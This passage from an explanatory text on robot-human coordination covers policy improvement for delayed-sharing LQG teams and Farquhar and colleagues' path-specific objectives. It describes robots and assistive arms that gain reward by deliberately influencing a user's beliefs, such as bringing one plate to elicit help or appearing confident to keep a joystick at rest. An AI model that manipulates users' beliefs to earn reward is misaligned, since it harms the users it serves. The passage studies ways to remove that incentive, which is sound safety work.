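*Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams* (Nguyen and Malikopoulos, 2026) presents a way to improve linear policies in teams whose members share all their data after a delay. With a delay of two steps or more, the best policies may be nonlinear, and even the best linear ones are impractical to compute. The method starts with a stable linear policy, keeps its response to shared data, and adjusts only how each member responds to differences between its recent private observations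 and what everyone could have predicted from the shared data.

An exact formula shows how the cost changes with each member's response. The researchers also interpret this formula as a least-squares problem. A program uses the surprises to estimate how each action should have differed, given both immediate and future costs, and then adjusts the response. It repeats this until the cost stops falling noticeably.

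In an example with two members and a delay of five steps, this reduced the cost by 28%. That is a large improvement on the starting policy, but it doesn't show how much better a nonlinear policy would be. The method also can't find improvements that require several members to change their policies together, such as the +4/−4 code, which lowers the cost only if both parties adopt it.

Linear policies aren't always readable either. In the example, each member multiplies its last five surprises by five different numbers, which is easy for software but not for someone holding a joystick. The method is therefore better suited to the arm's side of the policy, or to teams of machines. The legibility weight λ and Off-Belief Learning, both described earlier, account for the other party's interpretation more directly.

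Sometimes the designer can change the task so that a simple policy is the best one. For example, an arm can read the user's push and then move by itself, instead of blending the user's command with its own. For a single coordinate, this design meets the condition under which Bansal and Başar, in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, proved that linear policies are optimal. But the user then gives up direct control, which makes it harder to correct a push that the software has misread.

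### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

None of these changes removes the plate robot's reason to bring one plate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train agents without such incentives. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example. The method removes any reward that an agent would earn by changing those beliefs, rather than rewarding it for producing the right ones.

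A designer can score an action with a simulation that predicts its consequences but gives the delicate part the values it would have had after some default action. In a causal diagram, this cuts every path from the machine's action to the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a machine trained on these scores has no incentive to control the delicate part.

In the plate game, the robot earned 2.8 by bringing one plate and getting help, compared with 2.4 for doing all the carrying. If the person's belief about the robot is delicate and the default is to bring two plates, the simulated person never helps. The robot then scores 2.0 for bringing one plate and then two, and still scores 2.4 for bringing two plates twice. If the default is to bring one plate, the simulated person always helps, and the robot scores 2.8 for bringing one plate first and 3.2 for bringing two. With either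 default, the robot scores highest by bringing two plates on the first trip.

The same calculation removes helpful signals. Suppose a wide bend takes the arm 1 second longer but saves 3 seconds on average, because a user who notices it steers around the hidden glass. An arm with an ordinary reward for speed would take the bend, for a net saving of 2 seconds. If the simulation holds the user's beliefs fixed, the bend only adds a second, so the arm takes the shorter path. Likewise, the assistant that switched on logging to show the user whether CUDA was installed would have no reason to do so.

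A designer can restore such signals with fixed rules, such as "always switch on logging" or "always warn about glass". Another option is to treat only some beliefs as delicate. A designer can specify what the user should believe about whether a glass is on the table, because that question has a right answer, but it is much harder to specify how far the user should trust the arm. One movement may affect both beliefs, since a bend that warns about the glass can also make the arm look sure of its goal.

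Removing a system's incentive to influence its user doesn't stop it from doing so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method is safe only if the delicate part (here, the user) is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Users of assistive arms may not be stable in this sense. If they let go whenever the arm moves decisively, they will also let go when it does so just to save time.

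The method also depends on knowing what the user would have believed after the default action. Experiments alone can't establish this for effects that last more than one step, so the designer needs a good causal model of the user. If the model is wrong, the machine may still gain by influencing beliefs that the designer meant to protect.

### Which changes suit the robot arm?

When explicit channels take little effort to use, the designer should use them for both pieces of private information in the running example. The person can tap the cup on a screen, and the arm can sound a tone and highlight the hidden glass. The person then has no reason to exaggerate a push to show which object they want, and there is little reason for the arm to bend more widely than it needs to. A proportional push is more useful than a tap for showing exactly where on the tray to put the cup. A color code like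 Grover and Sahai's would save too little effort to justify the risk of confusing someone.

A person already pushing toward the glass may not have time to read a screen. Scheduled data could also arrive too late, since partial nesting requires information to travel at least as fast as the effects of actions. The arm needs a movement that people can interpret without instructions, and a familiar warning sound. The designer has to choose the movement beforehand from a small set of readable ones and test it with users who are busy with the joystick.

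If the arm's reward may differ from the user's goals, the designer should change the reward before adding more communication. An arm that earns reward whenever the joystick is at rest could make itself look confident through a screen as easily as through motion. The simplest change is to stop rewarding joystick rest. If the designer wants to keep that reward because pushing the joystick tires the user, the simulation should hold the user's beliefs about the arm fixed when it scores a movement. The warning about the glass should then be a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the reward.
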